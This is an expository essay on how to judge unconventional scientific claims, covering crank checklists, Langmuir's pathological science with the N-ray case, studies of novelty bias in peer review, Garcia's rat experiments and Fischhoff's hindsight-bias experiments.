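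In June 2023 a group of laboratories announced the first results of an experiment comparing Tononi's theory with a rival, global neuronal workspace theory, according to which the brain makes information conscious by broadcasting it widely. Some news reports described Tononi's theory as a leading one that had done well. That September, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience. They objected that the experiment had tested only some predictions by particular supporters, that these predictions did not really follow from the theory's core, and that the core itself was untestable. They also worried about the theory's influence on decisions about coma patients and abortion.

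Other researchers, including some who doubted the theory, thought the label was reckless. The philosopher David Chalmers compared it to dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute. *Nature Neuroscience* published a fuller exchange in March 2025. The critics repeated that the theory's central claims could not be tested empirically. Tononi and colleagues replied that the dispute was between two approaches to consciousness, and that their opponents assumed from the start that consciousness must consist of the functions a brain performs. In a third article, Alex Gomez-Marin and Anil Seth argued that the field would do better without the accusation.

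In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues published the best-developed argument that Tononi's theory is untestable, which they called the unfolding argument. For any network with feedback loops, one can in principle build another without loops that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. According to Tononi's theory, the network without loops has a Φ of zero, so it isn't conscious. But the two networks would behave identically, including in what they reported about their experiences, so no experiment that relies on behaviour could show that only one was conscious. Defenders of the theory answer that Doerig and colleagues assume behaviour is the only admissible evidence. They want to start with human beings, who know that they are conscious, and see how experience varies with the structure of their brains.

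The full results of the 2023 experiment appeared in *Nature* in April 2025. Supporters of both theories had helped to set the predictions in advance. The researchers showed images to 256 people and recorded their brain activity by three methods. Supporters of integrated information theory had expected areas at the back of the brain to stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image, but the team did not find this. They had also expected activity in those areas to last as long as the image, and in some of them it did. The rival theory did no better. Its supporters had predicted a burst of activity when an image disappeared, which was mostly absent, and they had expected the front of the brain to carry more information about what people saw than it did.

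To a follower of Popper, the missing synchronisation shows that at least some version of Tononi's theory can fail a test. Tononi's critics can answer that the failure did not count against the theory's core, so the experiment never tested the core. Lakatos would not have objected to a core protected from refutation, since he thought every good research programme had one. He would have asked whether the predictions followed from the core or were merely added to it, which the two sides dispute. Hansson's definition of pseudoscience requires a theory to contradict a body of reliable knowledge, but there is no agreed body of knowledge about how brains produce consciousness.

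## Warning signs in how a proposer behaves

Most of the philosophers' criteria require either years of results or a specialist's knowledge, and someone opening an unsolicited manuscript often has neither. The proposer's conduct is much easier to see. A reader can notice in seconds that the writer compares himself to Galileo in the covering letter, but may need weeks to find the mistake in two hundred pages of physics.

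In *Misunderstood Visionary?*, a physicist describes receiving many new theories by email and discarding most of them as soon as the usual pattern appears. A few sound well reasoned, and the physicist works through these with interest, but every one so far has had a fundamental flaw. When the physicist gently points it out, a few proposers say thank you, but the great majority reply quickly and angrily.

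Jeremy Bernstein, a physicist who also wrote for the *New Yorker*, began to hear from such people after he published a popular article on Einstein. Canadian Cynic's *In the spirit of science and crankery* (2005) reprints parts of Bernstein's 1977 essay about them. A stranger telephoned to say that Bernstein's book on elementary particles was one of the greatest contributions to thought since Newton. The man had written a treatise that, he said, solved every problem the book left open and explained the origin of the Moon. Bernstein refused to read it, and six months later the man's friend called to try again.

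Ignoring people because of how they write is a defensible way to save time, but it doesn't settle whether their theory is false.

### The main checklists

Martin Gardner describes two main traits of the crank in the first chapter of *Fads and Fallacies in the Name of Science* (1957, first published in 1952). The more important is isolation, meaning a lack of fruitful contact with other researchers. The other is a tendency towards paranoia, which he says shows in five ways: the crank thinks he is a genius, regards his colleagues as blockheads, believes they are persecuting him, attacks the greatest scientists and the best-established theories, and often writes in jargon he has invented.

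Gardner hoped that readers would learn to recognise a crank at first meeting, as an experienced doctor can diagnose some ailments when a patient walks in. However, he thought that people were cranks because they persisted with claims that all the available evidence contradicted, not because they had these traits. A reader has to examine the claims to find out whether the evidence contradicts them.

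The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Irving Langmuir was interested in honest professionals who fool themselves. In a 1953 talk at General Electric, which a colleague later transcribed as *Pathological Science* (Langmuir, 1968), he listed six symptoms of what he called "the science of things that aren't so". Most of them concern the reported effect, not the person reporting it.

Fred Gruenberger tried to turn such impressions into a score in *A Measure for Crackpots* (1962). The RAND Corporation issued the paper, and *Science* published a version in 1964. Five of its thirteen items concern the work: whether others can verify it, whether it makes predictions, whether it uses controlled experiments, whether it satisfies Occam's razor, and whether it leads to further results. The next two are authority and the ability to communicate. The other six are humility, open-mindedness, paranoia, a "dollar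 complex", a "statistics compulsion" and the "Fulton non sequitur". The Fulton non sequitur is the argument that because people were wrong to laugh at Robert Fulton's steamboat, those laughing at the proposer must be wrong too.

Gruenberger applied his measure to a universally recognised scientist, a widely discredited crackpot, and advocates of extrasensory perception, whom he treated as a middle group still open to debate. He concluded from this that one can put a number on a theory's merits. But telling a famous scientist from a notorious crackpot is an easy test, because the scorer already knows the answer.

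The mathematical physicist John Baez wrote the best-known list, partly as a joke. Baez, in *The Crackpot Index*, gives every theory a starting credit of −5 points and then adds points for 36 faults. Some of them are:

| Fault | Points |
|---|---|
| Each statement that is widely agreed to be false | 1 |
| Each logically inconsistent statement | 3 |
| Each word in capital letters | 5 |
| Offering prize money to anyone who finds a flaw | 10 |
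| Suggesting that one deserves a Nobel prize | 20 |
| Referring to time spent in an asylum | 30 |
| Comparing oneself to Galileo | 40 |
| Claiming a revolutionary theory without any concrete testable predictions | 50 |

By a rough count, only a quarter of the 36 items are purely about what the theory says. The weights are also odd, taken literally, because a writer could make 39 false statements and still score less than someone who mentioned Galileo once. The weighting makes some sense for a list that people can use without knowing physics, since they may not be able to spot the false statements.

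### X-rays and N-rays

Two announcements of invisible radiation, made eight years apart, are a good test of Langmuir's symptoms. Both came from established physicists, so the proposers' standing does not distinguish the two claims.

At the end of December 1895, Wilhelm Röntgen of Würzburg reported that an electrical discharge tube gave off rays that passed through cardboard, wood and flesh. The rays made a chemically coated screen glow two metres away and left shadows of bones on photographic plates. Many laboratories already had suitable tubes, and within weeks physicists elsewhere were taking similar pictures.

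In 1903 René Blondlot of Nancy, a member of the French Academy of Sciences, announced a new kind of ray, which he named N-rays after his city. He said they came from hot wires and other sources and passed through aluminium but not iron. To detect them, an observer sat in a dark room and judged whether a very faint light looked brighter when the rays fell on it. Blondlot said this took great skill and that the observer must not look straight at the light. He later reported that a brick left in the sun stored the rays, that people gave them off, and that a loud noise spoiled the effect.

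| Langmuir's symptom | X-rays | N-rays |
|---|---|---|
| A barely detectable cause produces the largest effect, and a stronger cause adds nothing | No. The glow weakened with distance from the tube | Yes. Ten bricks did no more than one |
| The effect stays close to the limit of detection | No. It showed clearly on photographic plates | Yes. Observers judged changes in a light they could barely see |
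| Claims of great accuracy | No | Yes. Blondlot located a beam to a tenth of a millimetre, using slits two millimetres wide |
| Fantastic theories contrary to experience | Partly. Röntgen suggested a kind of wave that nobody had detected | Yes. Blondlot said the rays did not follow the ordinary laws of science |
| Excuses invented on the spot to meet criticism | No | Yes. Blondlot used the same remark to explain away the impossible accuracy |
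| Supporters rise to about half, then dwindle to none | No. Acceptance was quick and lasting | Yes. About half the papers at one stage confirmed the rays |

In the first weeks, a reader of Blondlot's papers could have noticed that the results depended on judging a very faint light by eye. That alone was a good reason for caution, whereas Röntgen had photographs. A critic could also have asked for a stronger source, to see whether the effect grew. The other symptoms appeared only as the work continued, and the last appears only when a dispute is nearly over. Röntgen's rays were real even though his guess about the waves was wrong, so a faulty theory was poor evidence against them.

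The American physicist Robert Wood visited Nancy in 1904, and later described the visit to Langmuir. Blondlot was using an aluminium prism to split the rays into components, and he measured to two or three significant figures how strongly each one bent. Wood asked him to repeat some of the measurements, and pocketed the prism in the dark. Blondlot got the same results as before. If the prism had been bending anything, the readings would have changed without it, so they must have come from Blondlot's expectations. Wood published what he had done, and Langmuir says that this finished Blondlot.

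German physicists showed how an honest observer could make such a mistake. In one of Blondlot's tests, observers waved a hand in front of a dimly lit sheet of paper and checked whether N-rays made the hand easier to see. Ernst Pringsheim found that observers who didn't know where the paper was "saw" the hand just as well when the hand was behind the paper. They knew where their own hand was, and in such dim light they couldn't tell whether they were also seeing it.

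Langmuir's symptoms are reasons to run a test like Wood's, but they can't replace one, because some real effects show them too. In 2015 the LIGO observatory in the United States detected gravitational waves that changed the length of its four-kilometre arms by less than a thousandth of the width of a proton. The signal was close to the limit of detection, and the claimed accuracy was extraordinary.

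### Einstein in 1905

In his essay, Bernstein imagines that he is a professor in Bern in 1905 and gets a call about a new theory of space and time from a patent examiner he has never heard of. He asks how he could have known that the caller, Albert Einstein, was not a crank, and finds two clues in Einstein's paper.

The first clue is that the theory connects with established physics. Newton's mechanics worked extremely well for ordinary objects, so any replacement had to give nearly the same answers for them. Einstein's did. For example, it implies that a moving clock runs slow by a factor of

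√(1 − v²/c²)

where v is the clock's speed and c is the speed of light. On a train at 30 metres per second, this differs from 1 by about 5 parts in a thousand trillion, which nobody in 1905 could have noticed. At nine-tenths of the speed of light the factor is 0.44, so the clock would run at less than half its normal rate. Crank theories, Bernstein writes, usually "start and end in midair".

Bernstein's other clue is that the paper makes many definite predictions. It gives formulas for how electric and magnetic fields deflect fast electrons, and physicists were already doing experiments on such deflection. Bernstein borrows a phrase from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli to say that crank theories of physics "aren't even wrong". He had never seen one that offered a new quantitative prediction.

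Bernstein's tests are good at identifying proposals that are worth checking, but a false proposal can pass both. Einstein's theory passed them, yet in 1906 Walter Kaufmann, who had been measuring the deflection of fast electrons for several years, reported that his results contradicted Einstein's formulas and agreed better with a rival theory. Later experiments favoured Einstein. The false claim that N-rays existed would arguably have passed as well, because another invisible ray was easy to believe in so soon after X-rays, and Blondlot gave exact numbers for how N-rays bent.

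Behaviour checklists give a less clear answer about Einstein. *Misunderstood Visionary?* includes an eight-question quiz and treats four yes answers as a warning. In 1905 Einstein could have answered yes when asked whether he had an idea that might revolutionise physics, whether it was about space and time, and whether it might make him famous. He could probably also have said that his lack of an academic post was a barrier. The physicist who wrote the quiz admits that the scale isn't calibrated and that a high score doesn't mean the person is wrong.

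Gardner argues that Einstein's reputable opponents could not dismiss him as a crackpot, because he had published brilliant papers for years and was widely recognised. This argument fits the later disputes over general relativity better than it fits 1905, when few physicists knew his name. But even in 1905 he wasn't isolated in Gardner's sense. He had a physics degree from a leading technical university in Zurich, and the main German physics journal had accepted several of his papers. *The Education of Albert Einstein* records that he had tried hard to get a university assistantship and failed.

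### What kind of outsider

"Outsider" can mean several things. Einstein had the training but no university post. Wegener had a post and scientific training, but in meteorology rather than geology. Jim Carter, who owned a trailer park in Washington State, had neither. He devised a theory in which everything consists of tiny ring-shaped springs, and he tested it by blowing smoke rings with dustbins, rubber sheets and a disco smoke machine. Scientific American describes him as charming and practical, and the US Navy has used a device he invented for raising sunken objects.

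Lack of training is a worse sign in some subjects than in others. Amateurs who try to prove Fermat's Last Theorem tend to repeat mistakes that specialists learn to avoid, but someone who reports seeing a stone fall from the sky needs good eyesight more than training. Lack of an academic post seems a weaker sign than lack of training, because people fail to get jobs for many reasons. Einstein probably had trouble getting a post partly because he often criticised professors.

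Chris Caldwell adapted Baez's index for an email list about prime numbers. His version, *The PrimePages' Crackpot index*, subtracts 5 points for each refereed publication in a closely related area of mathematics. This is a reasonable way to credit relevant knowledge, though it favours people already accepted in the field.

### Correct proposers who would score badly

Gardner knew that some people who behaved like cranks had been right. He mentions Semmelweis and Robert Mayer. Mayer, a German doctor who helped discover that energy is conserved, suffered from severe mental illness. Semmelweis became very combative, and in open letters in 1861 and 1862 he accused professors of murder for rejecting his doctrine.

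But Semmelweis wrote those letters more than a decade after he introduced handwashing, and Mayer's breakdown came years after he first published his idea in 1842. A reader who judged either man's conduct when he first proposed his idea would have found much less to object to. Several items on the lists are partly consequences of rejection. People whose work is rejected by journals are likely to publish privately, speak to their own supporters and complain that nobody will listen. If experts have ignored them, the complaint is accurate. Conduct late in a dispute therefore reflects how others treated the proposer as well as how good the idea was.

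Gardner replies that modern science is different because its journals are open to bizarre theories and scientists are eager for new ideas. His argument is somewhat convincing for physics after 1905 but too optimistic as a general rule, since he was writing during the decades when American geologists were ignoring continental drift.

### Wrong proposers who would score well

Bergen Davis and Arthur Barnes of Columbia University had few of the traits Gardner described. In 1929 Davis told Langmuir's laboratory that alpha particles (helium nuclei) captured electrons only when the electrons moved at certain exact speeds. To find these speeds, Barnes counted flashes on a screen in the dark while an assistant adjusted the voltage. A change of a hundredth of a volt supposedly made the effect vanish.

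Davis and Barnes were glad to show Langmuir the experiment. Langmuir secretly asked the assistant to switch between the right voltage and a wrong one. At first Barnes still got the expected counts, because he could see the assistant sit back whenever there was nothing to adjust. Langmuir then told the assistant to keep pretending to adjust the voltage, and after that only about half of Barnes's twelve readings were right, which is what guessing would give. Barnes immediately blamed gas in the tube. Davis didn't believe Langmuir and presented the work to the National Academy of Sciences anyway. Unlike cranks, though, they eventually responded to criticism, publishing a note in 1931 that said they could not reproduce the effect and that suggestion might have influenced the counts.

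Fred Allison, working in Alabama, claimed to detect chemical elements and isotopes from tiny delays in how a magnetic field affected light passing through a solution. The chemist Wendell Latimer bet a sceptical colleague ten dollars that the method had merit, spent three weeks with Allison, then built the apparatus himself and won the bet. He published a detection of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, but could never repeat it. According to Langmuir, Allison also correctly identified twenty or thirty solutions that his colleagues had labelled in secret. Langmuir could not explain that success, and Allison's claims to have discovered new elements still proved wrong. Latimer was careful and Allison cooperative, so a checklist of behaviour would not have flagged either of them.

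A proposer can also imitate the outward signs of good science. *Initial Conditions Episode 5* (2022), a podcast from the American Institute of Physics, points out that Velikovsky circulated drafts to scientists and corresponded with Einstein, and that journals with their own peer review formed around his ideas. It also discusses Ralph Hartley, an accomplished scientist who never accepted relativity and favoured a much older explanation of gravity. Even Pauli, whose phrase Bernstein used against cranks, was fascinated by extrasensory perception.

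### Which signs carry more information

Warning signs in a claim's content should generally count for more than those in its proposer's behavior, because content bears on whether the claim can be true. A theory that contradicts itself is false whoever wrote it, and experiments can't support one that makes no predictions. The writer's spelling or opinion of himself matters only to the extent that people who write that way also tend to reason badly. But people have to judge content by what is known at the time. Scientific American's *Hermits and Cranks* notes that Gardner classed the expansion of the universe as highly debatable, though it is now almost certain.

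The most useful sign in a proposer's behavior is probably how they respond to a specific, competent correction. The theory improves only if they fix the error instead of just attacking the critic. Baez gives 5 points for each false, vacuous or inconsistent statement that a proposer keeps after careful correction, which seems low compared with the 40 for mentioning Galileo. This sign is hard to observe, though, because somebody first has to read the work and find the mistake.

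Good conduct can only slightly raise the chance that an idea is right. Suppose that 40 per cent of people with wrong ideas are polite, modest and well informed. Even if everyone with a correct idea had these qualities, the likelihood ratio for good conduct would be 1/0.4, or 2.5. A proposal with a 0.5 per cent chance of being correct would rise to about 1.2 per cent. Bad conduct could lower the chance by a larger factor if it were very rare among people who turn out to be right, but nobody knows how rare it is.

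No one seems to have tested any of these lists on a fair sample. That would mean collecting proposals as they arrived, having people score them without knowing the outcome, and waiting to see which were right. Gardner found his examples by searching a library for crank literature, and Langmuir chose effects he already believed were not real. The American Institute of Physics has a box of manuscripts sent to the physicist Alex Harvey, some of which still carry his notes saying "Throw out, crank theory". The authors mostly worked alone and had a high opinion of themselves. But Harvey collected theories he considered worthless, so the manuscripts can't show how often people with correct theories share these traits.

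## How expert reviewers treat unusual proposals

Specialists can read the two hundred pages of physics and look for the mistake instead of relying on the covering letter. Science depends on them to do this through *peer review*, in which researchers assess one another's grant applications and manuscripts. Whether reviewers treat unusual work fairly is partly an empirical question, which researchers have studied using experiments and journals' records. Studies of grant proposals tend to find a penalty for novelty, while the largest study of journal manuscripts found a small advantage.

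### An experiment with grant proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, took over part of a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school asked for research ideas on hormone-related disease and received 150 proposals, averaging about six pages. The team recruited 142 of the school's researchers, some of whom worked on the disease, and randomly assigned each of them 15 proposals. The researchers rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written it or who else was rating it.

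A librarian labelled every proposal with standard medical keywords. The team measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 21 million medical articles. They also compared the proposal's keywords with those on each evaluator's publications to see how close it was to the evaluator's expertise.

Evaluators were harsher on work close to their own. The closest evaluators scored a proposal about one point lower than the most distant ones did. Because the team assigned proposals at random, closeness must have caused the difference. If the team had used only the closest experts' scores, the average proposal would have moved 32 places in the ranking, and different proposals would have won.

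Highly novel proposals also scored lower. Among the less novel proposals, extra novelty raised the score, and the penalty came mainly from the most novel fifth. After adjusting for other differences, the team estimated that the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points below the least novel, but this estimate assumes a straight-line relationship between novelty and score.

The result for novelty is less secure than the one for closeness, because nobody can assign novelty to a proposal at random. The team had to adjust for the topic, the author's publication record and features such as the number of references, and had this information for only 689 of the 2,130 scores. The penalty depends heavily on these adjustments, and without them it shrinks to a quarter of a point, which could easily be chance. Boudreau and colleagues argue, perhaps correctly, that the adjusted figure is more accurate,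 and they report that further adjustments generally made the penalty larger.

The team preferred the explanation that experts notice more faults in work they know well and misread ideas outside it. They also considered two others. If evaluators had been protecting their own careers, they would have been especially hard on proposals that were both novel and close to their own work, but they weren't. If novelty had only made proposals harder to judge, the scores would have been more spread out, but the spread was about the same. The team could not rule out that very novel proposals really were worse on average.

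In a more recent field experiment, 354 evaluators assessed 101 designs for a robotic arm that NASA wanted for a small flying robot. *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026), which reports the experiment, argues that a mixture of expertise helps to identify promising innovations. But engineering designs are easier to judge than scientific theories, because someone can build the arm and see if it works.

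### Manuscripts that already have results

Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, found that journals accepted novel manuscripts at a higher rate than conventional ones. They analysed the review files of about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 47 journals in the physical sciences. The journals had accepted 32 per cent of these manuscripts. After adjustments, the acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth.

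Editors were mostly responsible for the higher acceptance rate of novel manuscripts. Reviewers as a group neither favoured nor disfavoured these manuscripts, and they disagreed about them no more than about others. But at *Cell*, when two manuscripts had equally good reviews, editors were 18 percentage points more likely to accept one from the most novel fifth than one from the least novel fifth.

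The data have a serious gap. Teplitskiy and colleagues calculated novelty from the published version of each paper, so they had to leave out most rejected manuscripts they could not trace to a later publication. At *Cell* this removed about half of all rejections. Suppose a journal receives 100 novel and 100 ordinary manuscripts and accepts 20 of each. If 50 of the rejected ordinary papers later appear elsewhere but only 35 of the novel ones do, the acceptance rates in the data will be 29 per cent for ordinary papers (20 of 70) and 36 per cent for novel ones (20 of 55). The journal would seem to favour novelty although it treated both groups the same. The team checked a subset of *Cell* papers using the originally submitted reference lists and got similar results, but this does less to address the concern about papers that were never published.

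Even if the advantage is real, it doesn't contradict the experiment with grants. Teplitskiy and colleagues point to a model by Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom in which unbiased reviewers prefer safe ideas before the work is done and surprising ones afterwards. Suppose a reviewer gives a surprising hypothesis a 10 per cent chance of being true and a conventional one a 70 per cent chance. At the grant stage, the conventional project looks much better, so the surprising one has difficulty getting money for its experiment. If both teams do their experiments and get supporting evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20, the conventional hypothesis rises from 70 to 98 per cent and the surprising one from 10 to 69. The surprising paper has changed the reviewer's mind far more, so a journal looking for important results has good reason to prefer it.

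### What the studies count as novel

The studies also disagree partly because they measure different things.

| Study | What makes work novel | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Pairs of keywords that no earlier medical article had combined | Lower scores for the most novel grant proposals |
| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Pairs of journals in the reference list that other papers seldom cite together | Slightly higher acceptance |
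| Wang and colleagues | Pairs of journals in the reference list that no earlier paper had cited together | Slow recognition, but more big successes |

Teplitskiy and colleagues scored a manuscript's novelty by the more unusual pairs of journals it cited and its conventionality by the typical pair. A manuscript with mostly familiar references and a few strange ones could therefore score high on both. Conventionality helped a manuscript much more than novelty did. The most conventional fifth had an acceptance rate 19.9 percentage points above that of the least conventional fifth, although *Cell* was an exception. Manuscripts that cited a wide range of journals did worse, so a researcher who measured novelty by breadth could have reported a bias against novelty from the same data.

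None of these measures shows whether a paper contradicts anything specialists believe. A biologist who borrows a method from astronomy to count skin cells may cite a pair of journals that nobody has combined before, and no one will object. A physicist who denies relativity may cite only physics journals and count as conventional. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) found that 11 per cent of a sample of about a million articles published in 2001 combined journals in a new way. That is more than 100,000 articles, and very few of them can have been unconventional proposals like Chladni's or Wegener's. The studies are therefore mainly about unusual but conventional science. They give some idea of how reviewers react to unfamiliar work, but reactions to claims that seem impossible could be much worse.

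### What happened to the rejected papers

Wang and colleagues followed their articles for 14 years. They compared the most novel 1 per cent in each field with similar articles that had no new combinations, and found that the novel ones had 40 per cent higher odds of becoming one of the most-cited 1 per cent. In the first three years, however, the highly novel articles were less likely than the others to be among the most cited, and they overtook them only from the fourth year. They also appeared in journals whose impact factor (the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles) was 18 per cent lower. Better-known journals may have rejected them, or their authors may not have submitted to those journals. Novel work may also take longer to publish. Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) describes a study of about 700,000 papers in which journals took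 longer to handle the more novel ones.

A 40 per cent increase in the odds would raise a 1 per cent chance to only about 1.4 per cent. Nearly all highly novel papers still failed to become big successes.

Bloom's *Peer review and gatekeeping* (2014) describes how Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero traced manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014) reports that the journals accepted 62 of the 1,008 manuscripts, and that 757 of the 946 they rejected were later published elsewhere. The accepted papers received more citations on average, but the journals had rejected all 14 of the papers that went on to receive the most citations.

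That result suggests that the journals were no good at spotting exceptional papers, but it doesn't show that they were hostile to them. Rejects made up 92 per cent of the papers that were eventually published, so if the journals had drawn lots, they would still have rejected all of the top 14 about one time in three. Editors had turned away 12 of the top 15 without sending them to reviewers, but they did the same to roughly three-quarters of all the manuscripts. Fiona Godlee, the editor of the *British Medical Journal*, added that editors may turn down a good paper because it isn't relevant to their readers.

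Reviewers do seem able to recognise weak work, at least as measured by citations. Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, compared papers that one journal had rejected with the other papers in the journal that finally published them. The rejected papers received only about 40 per cent as many citations as the median paper there. According to EASE's *Peer review effectiveness* (2016), Siler and colleagues suggested that a strategy that raises the average quality of what a journal publishes may also make the journal more likely to reject unconventional or outstanding papers.

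Citation counts are a poor measure of whether a paper is correct. Researchers cite papers because they use the method, because the topic is fashionable, or because they want to refute them. Blondlot's N-rays were a success by this measure in early 1904, although they do not exist. Passing peer review does not mean that a paper is correct either. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel et al., 2025) mentions a finding that 18 per cent of the statistical results in psychology journals were wrong.

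### When it is rational to mark down novelty

A reviewer may be reasoning correctly when they score an unconventional proposal lower than an equally impressive ordinary one. Suppose 40 per cent of ordinary proposals in a field are sound, but only 2 per cent of unconventional ones. Suppose also that 80 per cent of sound proposals and 20 per cent of unsound ones impress a reviewer. An ordinary proposal that impresses the reviewer then has a 73 per cent chance of being sound, while an unconventional one has a less than 8 per cent chance.

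If the reviewer approves only proposals that are more likely sound than not, no unconventional proposal will get through. Out of 1,000, the reviewer will wrongly reject all 20 sound ones and make no other mistakes. A reviewer who approves every impressive proposal will wrongly reject only 4 sound ones but wrongly approve 196 unsound ones, for a total of 200 mistakes. The strict rule makes a tenth as many mistakes but rejects every correct idea. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a correct idea is worth compared with the cost of investigating a wrong one.

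Committees can also count the low base rate of correct unconventional ideas more than once. Suppose the base rate is 2 per cent, and three reviewers independently read the same proposal and find it impressive. If a good impression has a likelihood ratio of 4, each reviewer reports a chance of about 8 per cent, and a committee that averages the reports also gets 8 per cent. But three independent good impressions have a combined likelihood ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which raises the odds from 1:49 to 64:49, or a 57 per cent chance. By averaging, the committee has in effect counted the base rate three times. Reviewers with similar training are not fully independent, so the right answer is between 8 and 57 per cent. It would help if reviewers reported only the strength of the evidence and the committee applied the base rate once, at the end.

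Letting reviewers see each other's opinions may not help. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* describes two field experiments in which evaluators scored research proposals, then saw scores supposedly from other reviewers, which the researchers had randomly set higher or lower than the evaluator's own. Evaluators lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones, so a critic would influence other reviewers more than an enthusiast would.

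The base-rate argument is also easy to apply too broadly. A 2 per cent base rate might be fair for claims that overturn a well-tested theory, but it would be far too low for a diabetes proposal with an odd combination of keywords. The penalty for novel proposals in the medical school's competition therefore needs another justification, such as evidence that the most novel ones were less likely to work.

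### The rats that learned too slowly

The American psychologist John Garcia struggled to publish his experiments even though they were good. In the 1950s he noticed that rats exposed to radiation, which makes them ill, around the time they had a sweet drink later avoided that drink. In the 1960s he and his colleagues showed that this learning contradicted two rules that most psychologists accepted.

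One rule was that an animal can connect two events only if they happen close together, usually within seconds. Garcia's rats learned to avoid a flavour even when a drug made them sick an hour or more after they tasted it. Gradowski notes that a single pairing of taste and illness can be enough. The other rule was that an animal can learn to connect any signal with any consequence about equally well. Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water while lights flashed and a clicker sounded. They made some of the rats ill and gave others electric shocks. Afterwards, the rats that had been ill avoided the flavour but not the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the reverse.

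Leading psychology journals turned down much of this work, and two of the key papers came out in 1966 in *Psychonomic Science*, a less selective journal. Critics objected mainly that the results contradicted the theory. Decades of experiments had found that even short delays ruin learning, so it seemed more likely that Garcia had made a mistake than that the rule had such a large exception. One well-known learning researcher reportedly said that the findings were no more likely than bird droppings in a cuckoo clock. Critics also objected to the controls, because illness might make a rat wary of any strong taste, even one it had not tasted before getting ill. Ruling this out requires a group of rats that get the taste and the illness at unrelated times.

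The objection about controls was fair, and it gave Garcia a clear next step. Later experiments with such controls confirmed the effect, which is now standard in textbooks on learning. The objection from theory was weaker than it looked, because the earlier experiments had mostly used lights, sounds, food pellets and shocks, and their results were much weaker evidence about taste and sickness. A rat may not feel ill until hours after eating poison, so it would be useful for rats to be able to link the two despite the delay. The reviewers were right to start with a low probability, but they took it from the wrong reference class. They also had much less excuse than Wegener's critics, because any laboratory with rats and a drug that causes nausea could have repeated the experiment within weeks.

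### Papers that nobody writes

Journal records don't include the work that researchers decide not to attempt. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied this indirectly in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, whose title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die. They compared what happened in the small research areas of 452 eminent life scientists, who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, with what happened in similar areas whose leading scientist had lived.

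After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published about 21 per cent fewer papers in the area than expected, and everyone else published about 9 per cent more. Within five years the increase had made up for the decline. The additional papers came mostly from scientists who had worked in other fields, and few came from the star's established rivals. The number of new papers in the top 1 per cent by citations rose by nearly 40 per cent, while the number of little-cited papers hardly changed.

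Few of the stars were in a position to block newcomers. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on grant review panels for the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. The growth was concentrated in areas that had lost an especially eminent scientist. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous figure. They also find some evidence that a star's close collaborators can keep newcomers out after the star dies, particularly when those collaborators control funding or journals.

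This only partly supports Planck. The newcomers drew on different sources and seldom cited the star, but they worked on the area's main topics and generally did not overturn its accepted views. The study shows that a leading scientist's presence can keep good work out of a field, but not that it keeps out correct unconventional ideas.

Academics need to publish in their field's journals to keep their jobs, and Gradowski argues that working openly on a fringe theory puts this at risk, even for those sceptical of it. Fear of this may be why *Nature* printed nothing on continental drift before 1960. Frederick Vine wrote in 1977 that it was as though no geologist in the Northern Hemisphere would risk his reputation on a full-length article. The zoologist Robin Baker, who claimed in the 1980s that people can sense the Earth's magnetic field, told Gradowski he left academia because of the ridicule.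 His critics say he didn't understand how to control a psychological experiment, and scientists still disagree about whether humans have such a sense.

Ridicule probably discourages some bad ideas. But a professor has much more to lose from it than a retired engineer with a theory of everything, so it discourages the people whose unconventional proposals are most likely to be right. Reviewers then receive a larger share of their proposals from people with little training and nothing to lose. This lowers the proportion of proposals that are correct and makes the reviewers' suspicion more accurate.

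## How hindsight and selected stories distort the record

Garcia's reviewers look foolish today partly because readers already know that his rats did learn. People who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which is called *hindsight bias*. Selection also makes stories like his misleading, because writers retell the stories of ridiculed people who were right and forget most of those who were wrong.

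### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments on hindsight bias in 1975 (reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff, 2003). Students at two Israeli universities read short accounts of events they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as what had really happened. Each group got a different outcome, so three of the four read something false. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, based on the account.

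| Outcome of the war | Average estimate, students told no outcome | Average estimate, students told this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four different events. In all 24 comparisons, students who read that an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability than students who read no outcome, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reading the outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the effect was greatest for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

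Some of the increase might be sensible. Someone who hears that the Gurkhas won has learned something about mountain warfare, and nobody can say what the correct probability was for a war that happened once. Fischhoff therefore ran two more experiments that had a right answer. He told 80 students an outcome and asked them to respond as they would have if they hadn't known it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who hadn't been told. Another group guessed what uninformed students had answered, and those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points too high.

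Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who had read that the British won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read no outcome rated it at 4.3.

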